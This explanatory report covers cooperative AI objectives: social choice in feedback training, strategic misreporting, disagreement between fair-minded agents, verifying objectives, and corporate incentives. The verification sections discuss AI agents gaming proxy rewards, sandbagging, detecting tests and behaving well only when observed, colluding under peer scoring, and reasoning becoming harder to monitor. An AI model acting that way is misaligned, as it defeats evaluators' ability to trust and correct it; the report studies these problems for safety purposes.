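A developer who wants to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them needs different data. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as an answer worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest, but the first has the higher product. One comparison per person can't distinguish such cases. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

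An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, find hidden voting rules in other systems too, including learned auctions and ranking models. If training is an election, it matters who can vote, and the raters who compare a sales agent's answers may include none of the warehouse workers or suppliers its decisions affect. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that everyone affected should have a say in the training objective, how much weight each group gets, and whether to build the system at all. They suggest that a council advised by experts could set the weights. The council would also need a voting rule, but it could debate that choice in public.

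### Why stakeholders may misreport what they want

So far we have assumed that the stakeholders tell the truth. In the example of the three policies, the workers get 1 if the agent maximises the sum. If they claim that policy B is worth 8 to them instead of 4, B's sum rises to 17 and the agent chooses B. The company can respond by claiming that policy A is worth 20. If both sides exaggerate, the sum no longer measures anybody's welfare.

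Asking for rankings limits the exaggeration but does not end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 15 voters and four options, in which z beats x by 52 points to 51 under the Borda count. One voter likes y most but prefers x to z. She can make x win by 52 points to 51 by moving x to the top of her ballot and z to the bottom.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that this problem is general. Suppose a voting rule accepts any rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and allows at least three options to win. Then either one voter always gets their way, or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. The theorem does not cover choices between two options, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. It also does not show that people will lie, since a successful lie usually requires knowing how others will vote. A company's AI agent may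 be better than a person at working out how others will vote.

Payments can encourage honesty, but Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can still block worthwhile deals, even between two parties. A supplier knows what an order would cost it, and a retailer knows what the order is worth to it, but neither knows the other's figure. If the possible costs and values overlap, no set of rules can meet all these conditions: both sides do best by being truthful, neither expects to lose by taking part, no outsider puts in money, and every worthwhile deal goes ahead.

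For instance, suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the best rules, a deal goes ahead only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, and the two sides lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains. An outsider could make the other worthwhile deals go ahead by letting the retailer pay only the supplier's stated cost while the supplier receives the retailer's stated value. Neither would then have a reason to lie, but the outsider would have to pay the difference, which is the entire gain from the deal.

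The theorem allows for both trade and honesty, but it means that rules which keep both sides honest without a subsidy will sometimes prevent a deal that would have benefited them both. The contracts in *CoopEval* avoided this problem because every player knew the payoffs.

Training on human feedback involves a similar choice between keeping raters honest and getting good results. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that estimate each rater's preferences and then maximise either the average welfare or the welfare of the worst-off rater. In the worst case for one of these methods, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result for everyone by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

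They also prove that if a method gives none of its k raters any reason to lie, its worst-case welfare is at most 1/k of the best possible. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one rater, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed options, both of which may be bad.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians instead. The method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, such as its length, and takes the middle value. If five raters' weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last rater claims 500, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. Raters therefore have little to gain by lying. Under certain assumptions, the result also approaches the best possible as the number of raters and comparisons grows. One assumption is that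 the model can change each feature without affecting the others. A median also ignores strong feelings in a minority. If three workers don't care about a feature and two care intensely, the median weight is 0.

Another truthful method is to pick a stakeholder at random for each decision and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie makes the agent serve them worse when they are picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce this lottery, at least approximately, by varying its answers. In theory, the lottery can lose an unlimited amount of welfare, because it may often follow a majority with a weak preference and badly harm a few people with a strong one. On four sets of real choices, including those that Lee and colleagues collected at the food charity, the loss was limited. In the food and kidney-donation data, people mostly agreed on which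 factors mattered but differed over how much each one mattered.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary feedback training, which pools everyone's comparisons, gives raters no reason to lie if they always choose the answer they prefer. Raters compare two answers at a time, and the model chooses between them in proportion to the votes, so exaggerating gains nothing. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues because they studied a different method.

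Developers can also train a set of rules to discourage lying. They measure how much each participant could gain by misreporting and penalise the rules for that gain. An and Du warn that the search for profitable lies during training may miss some. The rules then seem to discourage lying in tests but fail when participants search harder.

### When fair-minded agents fail to cooperate

Even if everyone reports honestly, two companies may train their agents on different welfare functions. The two players' payoffs in the Bach and Stravinsky example mirrored each other, so tossing a coin was an obviously fair way to choose a concert. Stastny and colleagues use a version without that symmetry.

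| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose Bach, they get 4 and 1, which is the higher total. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, which is the higher minimum. Suppose the first agent's developer trained it to maximize the total and the second's trained it to maximize the minimum. The first then chooses Bach, the second chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing, even though neither is selfish and each weighs the other's payoff equally with its own. Choosing between the two outcomes by a coin toss would give them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product, but neither developer trained its agent to maximize the product.

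Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and tested it in a game where two small neural networks collected coins on a grid. To collect the most valuable coins, both players had to step on them together, but one gained more from them than the other. One welfare function, the sum of the players' rewards, was highest if they took only these coins. A second subtracted a penalty for inequality, so it allowed the player who gained less to take some other coins.

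The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best outcome under at least one of the two functions. "Either" means the agent could use both.

| | Second uses sum | Second uses inequality penalty | Second uses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First uses sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First uses inequality penalty** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First uses either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

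The score fell to 0.12 when the first agent used the sum and the second used the inequality penalty, but it was 0.92 with the roles reversed. This is probably because each agent punished behaviour it took for cheating. An agent trained on the sum would treat it as cheating if its partner took extra coins, even if the partner was only correcting an inequality. With the roles reversed, the less fortunate player had no incentive to take extra coins, so there was nothing to punish.

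The flexible agents, which could use either function, first checked whether their partner's behaviour fitted another function on their list. If it did, they sometimes switched to that function. They punished their partner only for behaviour that fitted none of the functions on the list. Making the first agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.91.

An agent that accepts either function can be exploited, because it ends up using whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. In the concert game, using the sum gives the first player 4 and the second 1, while using the lowest payoff gives each player 2. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to choose the fair-sounding function that favors it and train its agent to accept no other. If both do so, their agents fail to cooperate. Stastny and colleagues show that the trade-off between being flexible and avoiding exploitation is partly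 unavoidable, because an agent that reaches good outcomes with many kinds of partner must sometimes give way to them.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When the extra policy is worth 12 to the workers, Nash's rule selects policy C and Kalai and Smorodinsky's selects B. Two negotiators who use different rules could therefore each consider the other's proposal exploitative, even if both know every payoff.

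Current language models nearly always reach an agreement, but many of their agreements are poor. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. Claude got nearly all the available gains in 21.2 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 per cent. For each model, only about 8 per cent of agreements were also fair, even though the standard for fairness allowed one side to take about 72 per cent of the gains. The experiment did not give the models conflicting welfare functions, so it can't show how much of the poor performance comes from disagreement about fairness.

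The simplest remedy is for companies to agree on a welfare function before they train their agents. Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to discuss which principles should decide between outcomes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes agents that reason about shared norms and make value-based commitments to each other, though it leaves open how to check a negotiator's integrity.

Another approach accepts that agents may disagree and tries to limit the damage. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each agent is a program that can read the other's code. It has a default plan and a set of outcomes it would accept instead if the default plans lead to a bad result. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without making the other worse off. In the concert game, each side could insist on its favourite but, if that fails,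 accept as little as it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome. The first player would then get at least 2 and the second at least 1, instead of nothing. But competing companies may not want to show each other their code.

Agreeing on a welfare function also shifts the dispute to what the payoffs are. Stastny and colleagues assumed that both agents knew the payoffs. In a real negotiation, if two companies agree to maximize the sum of their payoffs, the second can claim that Stravinsky is worth 4 to it instead of 2. This raises the sum for Stravinsky to 6, and the first company, if it is honest, accepts Stravinsky.

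## Can anyone verify that an AI system has a cooperative objective?

Suppose two companies agree to train their negotiating agents to maximise the sum of both companies' payoffs, and both report those payoffs honestly. Each still has to trust what the other says about the training. A company that secretly trained its agent to maximise its own profit would benefit from the agreement, just as greedy agents did well against the cooperators that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards. Customers and regulators face the same problem when a developer says its model has a cooperative objective.

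### Three separate questions

Verifying that an AI system has a cooperative objective involves asking whether the developer used the stated objective in training, whether the model acquired it, and whether the model will act on it in new situations. Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

An outsider could check what a system was trained to do by inspecting its reward program and training records, but developers rarely show these to anyone. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, note that even when a developer publishes a model's principles, outsiders cannot tell from them how the model weighs those principles against payoffs. They propose legal protection for developers that disclose information about their reward models and pass behavioural tests. If a model later caused harm, a court would presume that its developer had not been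 negligent unless someone proved otherwise.

The disclosure would have to include the weight that the reward gives to customers' gains. A developer could truthfully say that its reward counts those gains even if their weight were only 0.01. An agent needs a weight above one half to cooperate in a single round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, so this agent would defect, as a selfish one would.

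Even full disclosure would not show what the model learned. Tennant and colleagues trained a utilitarian agent that learned a habit of cooperating instead of the objective in its reward. Trivedi and colleagues stress that other parties adapt once a system is in use, so a model that did learn the right objective may still face conditions unlike those in its training.

### A score that rises while nobody gains

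Developers have to reward something they can measure, called a proxy, because they can't reward cooperation itself. An agent may find ways to raise the proxy without becoming more cooperative.

For example, suppose a company wants its sales agent to be accommodating, so it rewards the agent for the size of its concessions. The agent has been selling a part for $100 without haggling, which scores 0. It learns to open at $120 and come down to $100. Now it scores 20, but the customer pays the same price and the sale takes longer. If it opens at $150 and comes down to $110, it scores 40 and the customer is worse off. The company could add the final price to the score, but then the agent might gain by supplying a cheaper part.

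Measures of cooperation between sellers can fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues report that untrained GPT-4o agents in the pricing experiment by Lu and colleagues sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. That price brings the most profit, so above it the sellers earn less and the customers pay more. Anyone who measured cooperation by how well the sellers avoided undercutting each other would have recorded an improvement.

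### Different objectives, same record

A good proxy would still leave the agent's motive unclear. For example, three agents might each play the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a partner that cooperates until the agent defects. One agent is selfish but expects many more rounds. Another is prone to guilt, with a penalty *g* of 1/2. The third gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. All three cooperate in every round, so their records are identical even after a thousand rounds.

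| | Many rounds to come, partner cooperates | Last round, partner cooperates | Last round, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| **Prone to guilt** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Full weight on partner** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Announcing the last round exposes the selfish agent, and a partner that defects tells the other two apart. But some objectives would still look alike. An agent with a weight *w* of 0.6 on its partner's payoff cooperates in all three columns, and so does an agent with a weight *k* of 0.6 on what would happen if everyone did the same. Telling these two apart requires different payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first agent defects against a cooperator because *w* would have to be above 2/3 for it to cooperate. The second still cooperates because *k* only has to be above 1/2.

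Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that watching an agent in a single task can never identify its reward, however much data is collected, because infinitely many rewards would produce the same behaviour.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates ambiguity about an agent's reward that always remains from ambiguity that an observer can remove by changing the agent's environment. A reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. But an observer can distinguish the selfish agent from the others by announcing the last round.

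*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers a case even closer to the example, in which two agents have the same reward but care about the future to different degrees. Under certain conditions, both agents' behaviour together determines the reward, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any decision. In a repeated game, the chance of another round determines how much the future matters. An observer who can vary that chance therefore learns more than one who watches a very long game.

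Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the exact reward is unnecessary if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. A company whose agent will deal with one supplier for years may not care whether the agent is selfish, but it should if it later uses the agent for one-off sales.

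All these results assume that the agent chooses the best action for its reward or makes mistakes in a known pattern. They also assume that it acts the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest, the largest test of language agents in unfamiliar social situations. The contest used Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Twenty-five teams entered agents, all built on the same small Google model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which could give it a memory or do its arithmetic.

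The scenarios came from five settings:

- merchants haggling over prices
- friends choosing a pub, any of which might turn out to be closed
- workers deciding whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

In some scenarios, copies of the entered agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the strangers around it behaved. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 new ones with different times, places, numbers of players and other characters. Some of the new characters were not inclined to cooperate.

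The organisers decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative in each setting, and they based the score on how much of the group behaved that way, so they did not have to compare one character's welfare with another's. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The average was almost 0.9 in one scenario but below 0.5 in most.

An agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, and the best ones stood out mainly for their skill at persuasion. Common failures included losing track of the task and making selfish decisions.

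Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues suspect the teams fitted their agents too closely to those scenarios. If so, the agents' good conduct did not carry over even to new versions of settings the designers already knew.

Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The contest would still be limited with a better model, because the organisers mostly chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goals only by finding gains for everyone. A selfish agent with enough skill could get a perfect score in those scenarios, and a clumsy agent with a cooperative objective would do badly. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent will cooperate when that serves its own goals, but not evidence of what it will do otherwise.

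### Estimating a model's preferences

Daniel Chen and colleagues propose measuring AI systems' motives more directly before deployment, using a method economists have applied to people for decades. Economists have people play games that pit self-interest against fairness, then estimate how much weight each person gives to guilt, envy and similar motives.

They tried this on GPT-4o, using the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. In 50 sessions, the model chose an action in each role and predicted what its partner would do. The table compares the resulting estimates with those for people who had played the same games.

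| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| **Envy** | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| **Weight on "what if everyone did the same"** | about 0 | 0.10 |

The guilt estimate for GPT-4o is well above the 1/3 needed to return cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and the estimate for humans is below that. This fits how often each returned cooperation in the games Lu and colleagues studied.

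The figure of 0.67 is open to doubt, however, because GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs and had little to do with its predictions about its partner. A model that returned cooperation out of habit would also get a high estimate for guilt, since nothing else in the formula could account for its choices. Chen and colleagues accept that a few numbers can summarise any set of choices, but they argue that a profile is useful only if it also predicts behaviour in situations not used in the estimate.

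Their evidence for this comes from the "moral" version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained on the formula about everyone doing the same. The three people who wrote the proposal all worked on that study. The model's score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and its accuracy on part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97. It made things up as often as before. The training clearly had wide effects, but the formula doesn't obviously predict any of them, and it wrongly predicted high prices in the pricing experiment. The estimates are useful for comparing models in games like these, but they can't yet be used to forecast how a model will behave elsewhere.

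A company might also cheat by adding a layer of software that detects well-known games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the payoffs and the story around each game, so that a tester never has to repeat one. They add that testers could spot a crude layer because it would play fair whatever the stakes. A better layer could respond to the stakes as a fair-minded agent would, and it would only need to detect that it was being tested. Models sometimes do this already, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending-machine simulation. Chen and colleagues want the law to treat deliberate test detection like the devices that carmakers used to cheat emissions tests.

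They would also tie each certificate to one version of a model, with its instructions, its tools and the decisions it may make. Changing any of these would require a new test.

### What an agent can hide and what it can't fake

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) develops a theory of what a tester can learn from an agent that adapts its behaviour to the test. The theory looks at an AI system's incentives and leaves its inner workings aside, just as an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how a bidder's brain works.

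In the model, a designer does not know an agent's objective, abilities or knowledge. The designer first announces a rule that links test results to permissions or rewards. The agent, which knows its own objective and abilities, takes the tests. It then receives permissions or rewards under the rule, learns about the situation and acts. Tests include exams, interviews, trial periods and even behaviour during training.

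The theory relies on a difference between testing for abilities and testing for objectives. An agent can't pass an exam that is beyond its abilities, though a capable agent can fail one on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But a selfish agent can pass a test of cooperation by behaving cooperatively until the test ends.

If developers retrain models whenever they catch them misbehaving, the misbehaviour that survives will be the kind that appears only when nobody is checking, even if the models never planned to hide it.

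The designer has to prevent an agent from hiding an ability during testing and then misusing it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer need only consider rules under which the agent does best by being honest about itself and then doing as the rule recommends, because one of these can achieve whatever any other rule could.

They also work out which behaviour such rules can produce. Suppose a rule intends one treatment for agent A and another for agent B. A values its own treatment at 3 and B's at 5, while B values both at 4. If each can pass for the other, no choice of bonuses keeps both honest. A will pose as B unless A's bonus is at least 2 larger than B's, but B would then pose as A to collect the larger bonus. If B isn't capable enough to pose as A, the larger bonus keeps both honest. The general condition extends this comparison to longer chains of agents that could pose as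 one another, and to what each agent does after the test.

### When evaluation works and when it is futile

Bergemann and colleagues apply the theory to a designer who can only set limits. To put their example in business terms, suppose a client hires an agent to maintain its software and pays by the hour. Each job needs between 0 and 100 hours, all equally likely, and only the agent can tell how many. A profit-seeking agent adds unneeded hours to each job. The client's loss is the square of the gap between the hours worked and the hours needed, and the client can only cap the hours per job.

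If the client knew how many hours an agent added to each job, the best limit would be 100 hours minus that padding. With 40 hours of padding, the best limit would be 60 hours. It would affect every job that needs more than 20 hours, because the agent would otherwise spend more than 60 hours on it. Those jobs need between 20 and 100 hours, and their average, 60, is the best single limit when losses are squared.

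Now suppose the agent could be either of two kinds. The client can test how long a job an agent can do, but a stronger agent can pretend to be a weaker one.

| | Longest job it can do | Padding | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger agents pad less** | | | |
| Weaker agent | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Stronger agent | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| **Stronger agents pad more** | | | |
| Weaker agent | 90 | 10 | 90 |
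| Stronger agent | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If stronger agents pad less, the test lets the client do as well as if it had known everything from the start. The stronger agent gets a limit of 90 for showing its strength and would get only 60 by hiding it. The weaker agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the test.

If stronger agents pad more, the test is useless. The stronger agent would fail it on purpose to get the limit of 90 meant for the honest-but-weaker one. The client can do no better than one limit for everybody. If the two kinds are equally likely, that limit is about 71 hours, too loose for one and too tight for the other. (In a mixed case, where only agents of middling ability pad heavily, the best rule groups those agents under one limit and gives more freedom to agents that prove they are stronger.)

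This result is less reassuring than it seems because the test measures only ability. The client infers padding from ability, using a relationship between the two that it is assumed to know already. Nobody has established such a relationship for real models, and Affonso's comparison of 25 models suggests that ability is a poor guide to how cooperative a model is.

Another of their results applies more directly to cooperative objectives. It concerns agents that are equally capable and differ only in how much they pad, so any agent can imitate any other. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if no agent's padding exceeds the best common limit, the client gains nothing by offering different limits to agents that give different answers. Under these conditions, only the agent's objective is in doubt, and a client that can only set limits gains nothing by asking the agent about it.

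A designer who can also give rewards can keep a stronger agent honest by offering a large enough bonus for admitting to an ability, as happened with A. But the theory assumes that the designer can make rewards as large as they like and gives up nothing by offering them. This is reasonable in training, where a reward is only a number. It is less clear what reward a client could offer a finished model.

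### What agents can reveal about one another

When there is more than one agent, the designer can check their reports against each other. Suppose two agents inspect a system that needs repair half the time. If the system needs repair, both find a fault. If it doesn't, one of them, at random, gets a false alarm and the other finds nothing. Both agents want to do the repair whether or not it is needed, and the client can't inspect the system.

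The client scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other's:

| | Other reports a fault | Other reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports a fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports nothing** | 1 | −1 |

If an agent has found a fault, there is a 2/3 chance that the other has too. Assuming the other is honest, the agent can expect 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 for lying. If an agent has found nothing, the other must have had a false alarm, so the agent gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. In both cases, an honest agent gets 2/9 more. The rest of the reward cancels each agent's preference for doing the repair and rules out any action except the one the client wants.

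In principle, the same method can get agents to reveal their objectives as well as their findings. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with large enough rewards it can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents of different kinds have different expectations about the others and the designer knows those expectations. But a profit-seeking agent and a cooperative one may well expect the same of their partners, in which case the scores can't distinguish them. The method is more promising for copies of one model, since each copy could treat its own objective as evidence about the others' objectives.

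Copies may also collude more easily. The theorem shows only that honesty is one equilibrium. In the repair example, one agent could always report a fault and the other always report nothing, whatever they found. Neither could raise its score by changing its own report, and the client would never get a repair. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.

Scoring agents against each other has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu and colleagues, who used such scores to retrain a language model that had learned to deceive. The training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. This is evidence about truthful answers, not about a model's objective.

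A related method makes agents with opposite biases compete. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both know the fair price for a job, but one would name a price 20 too low and the other 20 too high. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. Bergemann and colleagues construct rewards that depend on the gap between the two prices. With one choice of settings, the gap shrinks to a tenth of the difference between the biases, so here it falls from 40 to 4. Each agent then misses the fair price by 2, and the designer can work out both biases from the gap. Other settings bring the prices closer still. But if the designer doesn't know how the two biases are related, the designer can't work them out from the gap.

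The theory assumes that an AI system has stable preferences, at least under a given set of instructions. It also assumes that the designer can stick to an announced rule and can say how likely each kind of agent is. The agent goes through a single cycle of testing and acting, whereas real developers revise their rules as they learn. The theory also assumes that the agent knows when it is being tested. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that designers could use an agent's uncertainty about this to discipline it, but have not yet worked out how.

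### Reading an agent's source code

Tests would matter less if an agent's partners could read its program. Game theorists have studied this idea since the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium in 2004. In these games, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and the programs can read one another's code.

The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2, and neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's program would then defect. However, one extra space in either program's code ruins cooperation. A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's,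 but a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof. Oesterheld's program handles this mutual dependence by simulation instead of proof.

These programs don't need a cooperative objective. Even if a selfish company submitted one, its partner would be safe because the code determines what the program will do. The partner can read the code to check how the program will act, which is easier than verifying motives.

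Reading the code that people write for a language model won't show whether its objective is cooperative. That code mostly tells a computer how to multiply and add numbers, and it could be the same for a cooperative model and a selfish one. The difference is in the numbers that the model learned in training, and even the small model in the Concordia contest has nine billion of them. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the inner workings of language models, opens by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

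The Concordia agents could be partly inspected, because the code around the model was readable. The organisers had a language model summarise the strategy in each team's code and compare it with what the agent did. The strategy and the behaviour did not always match, often because of the agent's underlying model.

A company could instead run a copy of its rival's model and watch how it behaves, much as Oesterheld's program does. The company would need the model's weights and private instructions, which few competitors would hand over. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a single simulation would not show whether it reliably cooperates.

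### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's learned numbers do. For years their most ambitious aim was a complete account of a model's mechanisms, close to readable source code. Two of the leading teams have moved away from that aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

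One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, and another is that developers need the help now. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

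Translating a model's internal activity into words has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. More accurate rebuilding earns a higher reward, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

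Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An auditor who could detect this reliably would know which test results to discount. The method might also distinguish between the agents whose records look identical, if one of them cooperates while calculating how many rounds are left.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A description also covers only what a model is processing at one moment, while an objective is a pattern across many situations. A model that never represents the last round during an audit may still defect when it reaches that round.

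Bergemann and colleagues give a reason to combine this work with better training. In their model, reducing uncertainty about an agent's bias is worth more when the average bias is small, because the designer then allows the agent more freedom and an unexpected bias can do more damage.

Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools that turn the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

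## Would competing companies adopt cooperative objectives?

Even if outsiders could verify a cooperative objective, some company would still have to want it. Developers sell models to deployers, who choose them for the money the models will earn or save them. The people on the other side of a deal have no say in that choice.

### What buyers notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

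Four versions of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, determined who got what. Participants didn't know which market would count or that the models differed.

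In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. Participants scored the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the survey was too small to rule out a true gap as large as about 0.7. The participants were also colleagues selling things they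 no longer wanted, and they may care less about a few dollars than a shop would.

A firm that makes thousands of sales can measure a 13 per cent difference in price, even if no single customer can. Firms therefore have a reason to pay for agents that bargain well, and their customers may never complain. An agent that gives weight to the customer's payoff benefits someone who didn't choose the agent and may not notice.

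Some people want a considerate agent. One participant asked for friendly bargaining because the buyers would be coworkers and "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". But instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for the same tactics did not pay less. If that holds elsewhere, how an agent treats the other side depends more on which model the user gets than on what the user asks for.

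A cooperative objective need not cost a seller much. Suppose the seller's agent gives weight *w* to the buyer's payoff. Raising the price by $1 changes the agent's score by 1 − *w*, so with any weight below 1, it still scores best by getting the highest price it can. If hiding a fault in the bike would save the seller $10 and cost the buyer $30, hiding it changes the score by 10 − 30*w*, so the agent reveals the fault if *w* is above one third. With a weight of one half, the agent would haggle over the price as before but avoid tricks that hurt the buyer more than twice as much as they help the seller. A shop that depends on returning customers might accept that, but a company that makes its money from customers' mistakes would not. Any company would also worry about greedy opponents, which exploited the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards.

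### Keeping profit in check inside the company

A developer could choose a cooperative objective that its customers had not asked for if the people who control the company allowed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual corporate structures to limit the power of investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that these structures will probably not hold.

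The chapter takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. The shareholders face a social dilemma. Most would rather the company stayed clean, but each holds so few shares that refusing to sell would change nothing, so they all sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs may start polluting first, so that a bidder would have nothing to gain.

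OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders of this kind. According to the chapter, the greater threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who owned a stake in future profits. An ordinary shareholder can only sell or vote, but these groups can stop the company from working. Startups have little else to offer them, so they pay them in shares.

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered them all jobs. Within days, Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale completed a few months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

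The chapter describes its explanation of why people acted as they did as speculation, and employees may have trusted Altman more than the board. Whatever their motives, a board with full legal authority and no duty to make a profit could not carry out its decision.

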